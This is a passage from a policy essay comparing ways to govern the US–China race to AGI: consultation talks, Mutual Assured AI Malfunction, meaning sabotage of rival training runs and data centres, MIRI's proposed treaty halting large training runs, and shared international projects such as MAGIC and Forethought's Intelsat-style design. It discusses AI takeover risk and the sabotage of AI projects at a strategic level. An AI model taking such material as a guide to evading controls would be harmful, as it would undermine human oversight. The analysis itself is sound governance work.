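People who want the race to stop object to combining it with talks for a different reason. The Yeshiva World points out that Bessent presented the new dialogue without committing to any limit on the pace of AI. Both governments can now cite the dialogue when asked what they are doing about the danger, while their companies train larger models. A standing body would make this easier, because there would always be another meeting to wait for.

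The Cold War gives this objection some support. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated through most of the 1970s, and their 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers. The agreement allowed several warheads on each missile, and both countries then added them, so anyone reassured by the talks would have missed a large build-up.

However, talks do harm as cover only if they replace something stronger that would otherwise have happened. In late 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing is offering to limit its own frontier development, so talks have little to replace. Xie Feng, China's ambassador to the United States, told the audience at Bessent's speech that cooperation "may not resolve every challenge", but that "none can be resolved without it". Promoting cooperation is part of an ambassador's job, but countries do have to talk before they can agree on limits.

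The objection will be much stronger after a frightening accident, when voters might demand limits and governments could offer more consultations instead. The founders could reduce this risk by having the secretariat publish each year how often members consulted before releasing a model and whether any release changed as a result. They could also set a deadline for members to decide whether to negotiate limits. A government could still ignore the reports and the deadline, but it would have to do so publicly.

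### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that expected to lose the race for good might act before its rival won. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of Scale AI, based a strategy on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

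Under deterrence, each state spies on its rivals' AI projects. If it sees a rival making a bid for dominance, for example by having AI systems improve themselves with little human involvement, it first tries quiet sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that fails, it attacks the data centre or its power supply with cyberweapons, and as a last resort it bombs the building. Each state knows its own bid would meet the same response, so none makes one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading powers are already roughly in this position, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage.

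MAIM could restrain a government that talks cannot reassure. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state got 5 by racing alone and 4 if both states held back. Suppose a rival would detect and wreck a lone racer's project three times in ten, leaving the racer with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 3.5 on average, so a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too.

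But spies make mistakes, and a state that expects an attack whatever it does might as well race. Suppose that, with probability *f*, the rival mistakes a careful state for a racer and wrecks its data centres too. Care is then worth 4(1 − *f*), which falls below 3.5 once *f* exceeds one in eight.

Mistakes of this kind seem likely because under MAIM a state threatens to attack first on the basis of a forecast, whereas under nuclear deterrence it threatens to retaliate. Nobody has agreed on what counts as a bid for dominance, and a nervous rival might think that AI-written code already does. Important progress may also come from a better algorithm, which satellites cannot detect.

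Sabotage might not achieve much either. A company can keep copies of its weights in several places and restart a ruined training run, so an attack may delay the project by only weeks. It could also cut off hospitals and banks that use the same data centre, and the victim could retaliate with ordinary weapons. The threat of sabotage gives both sides reasons to hide and fortify their projects, or to strike first. Katzke and Futerman also expect a bid for superintelligence to invite attack, but they do not count on that threat to keep the peace.

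MAIM therefore depends on communication. A threat cannot deter a government that does not know what would trigger it, and a government that has held back needs some assurance that it won't be attacked anyway. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states clarify the steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities and make projects more transparent, possibly with inspections. A consultation body would be a reasonable place to work out these measures. A state could also use it to ask whether a failed training run was caused by a bug or by a rival's sabotage.

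Consultation is hard to combine with deterrence through sabotage, however. Even vague advance notice of a training run could help a saboteur, and a delegate whose state had corrupted a rival's run would presumably deny it.

### A binding treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, propose stopping any bid for superintelligence before anyone has to sabotage it. The halt could last for decades, until scientists know how to build superintelligence safely. The researchers consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next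 country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The halt therefore has to be global, though an executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run it.

The agreement would prohibit any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ calculations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models.

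To enforce these limits, governments would find the AI chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory, and supervise every large group of chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's advanced H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is this low so that a small hidden cluster would struggle to train anything near the frontier. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s would need something like two to four years to reach the prohibited level, though within a week or two they could break the rules by reaching the level that requires approval.

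Limits on computing are not enough, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. The agreement would therefore also ban some AI research, and officials would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. If a country refused to stop, the members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt its project. The treaty would specify when they could use this form of sabotage.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, so they include a staged version that builds slowly from the present situation. It makes sense for communication and advance notice of large training runs to come before limits, because they do not require anyone to stop and because governments cannot limit runs they do not know about. Governments would then have to locate the chips and admit inspectors before anyone could trust the limits.

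These early steps closely resemble a consultation body, but stopping there would defeat the purpose. Scher and colleagues regard a halt as the only acceptable response to the danger of an AI takeover. They write that nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, members who only consult would keep racing while comparing tests that cannot make a superintelligence safe.

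Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist. They also accept that their plan would give up the American lead, could expose sensitive information and could create some openings for authoritarian power. They thought the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in November 2025, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. A year later, AI does a growing share of AI research, and banned research will be harder to police if a few people with a modest number of chips can do it.

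Consultation and a treaty are still more compatible than any other pair of these approaches. A treaty needs people to draft its limits and argue about unclear cases, as the Standing Consultative Commission did for missile defences. The executive council would itself be a consultation body with unusual powers. The main conflict would be over membership. Scher and colleagues want as few governments as possible to be able to change the agreement, but the countries outside the council would be giving up frontier AI on terms that two others control.

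### A single shared project

States under a treaty still have to monitor one another. A shared project would put the dangerous work in one place, so members would have no separate projects to race with. Its supporters could fairly say that consultation leaves every competitor's laboratory running and does not remove the temptation to race.

Hausenloy and colleagues designed the MAGIC consortium to develop AI cautiously. Its scientists would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, redesign them to be safer, and build stronger ones only after proving the current ones safe. They would work on computers cut off from the internet, perhaps in Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Outside the consortium, cloud companies would block any training run above a set size.

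Any country could join MAGIC, but the project would shut out private companies and countries that did not sign, and non-signatories would also face export controls on chips. Even members might see little of the work, because staff would vet research before sharing it with scientists in signatory countries. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that security may require many participants in the ban but only a few in the research. Members whose scientists were kept out would have to wonder what the others were learning, which could recreate the original suspicion inside the project.

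Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes a design that concedes more to powerful states. Its model is Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. These countries already share intelligence or supply essential parts of the chip industry. The United States would get 52 per cent of the votes, so it could win ordinary decisions alone.

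Major decisions, such as what values to give a model or whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Washington would therefore have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders. Those eight would together hold only 15 per cent of the shares, but they would have switches to shut down the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights, so Washington could not simply take the finished AGI and leave.

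Forethought does not include China among the founders because it assumes the United States would refuse to accept it. It leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, some equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that kept training them would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought admits that the list of founders is unjust to most of the world's population.

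To Beijing, the project would look like the United States and its allies building superintelligence together. It would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for a lead long enough to pause at dangerous moments. It also lists racing or conflict as a possible result of leaving China out. If MAIM is right, the project's data centres would be the most attractive targets for sabotage.

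A consultation body could make such a project less alarming to outsiders. Chinese officials could regularly ask what the project was building and what the promise about sovereignty meant, and the project's members could explain a large training run before a foreign intelligence service discovered it. A consultation body would do less for MAGIC, which is supposed to include both rivals.

### Two states, six months from AGI

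Suppose Country A and its main rival are each about six months from AGI. Country A's analysts notice that the rival's largest data centre is using twice as much electricity as in the spring, although no new model has appeared. The rival notices that several of Country A's best-known researchers have stopped publishing. Each suspects a secret project, but the data centre is serving a popular chatbot and the researchers have moved to a medical software company.

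If both governments are trying to win, they speed up. Suppose Country A wrongly suspects its rival of running a secret AGI project and drops a two-month safety test. The rival sees Country A's release date move forward, takes this as confirmation that Country A is racing, and speeds up too. Both reach AGI sooner and with less testing because of a misunderstanding. If the rival really did have a secret project, though, Country A's hurry might have saved its lead.

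Under MAIM, each government would spy more and warn the other. If Country A were not satisfied with the reply, it might damage the data centre. That would harm the chatbot's customers without stopping any secret project, and it would give the rival a much stronger reason to start one.

A treaty already in force would deal with the problem best. It would make training a model anywhere near AGI illegal, and inspectors inside the data centre could check whether its chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Without one, six months is probably too short to negotiate a treaty and find all the chips. The two governments might manage an emergency freeze on large training runs, with inspectors at the few biggest sites.

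A shared project also has to exist before the crisis, because merging two projects during it would require each side to show the other the weights it has spent years protecting. If Forethought's project existed and Country A belonged to it, the members would tell the rival to stop training in return for benefits and promises. A government six months from AGI and convinced that its opponents were cheating would probably refuse.

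With a consultation body, Country A could ask about the electricity the same day, and the rival would have to discuss it. The rival's delegates could show usage figures for the chatbot and let specialists from a third country check them. Country A could explain where its researchers had gone. These exchanges might clear up both suspicions within a week, particularly if the officials were used to asking each other such questions.

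The talks would go worse if the rival were hiding a training run. Its delegates could lie, the body could not search the data centre, and each further meeting would give the rival more time. Country A would be wise to say at the start how long it would wait, and to ask to visit the data centre. Country A would learn something from a refusal, but would still have to decide whether to speed up, threaten sabotage or offer a freeze.
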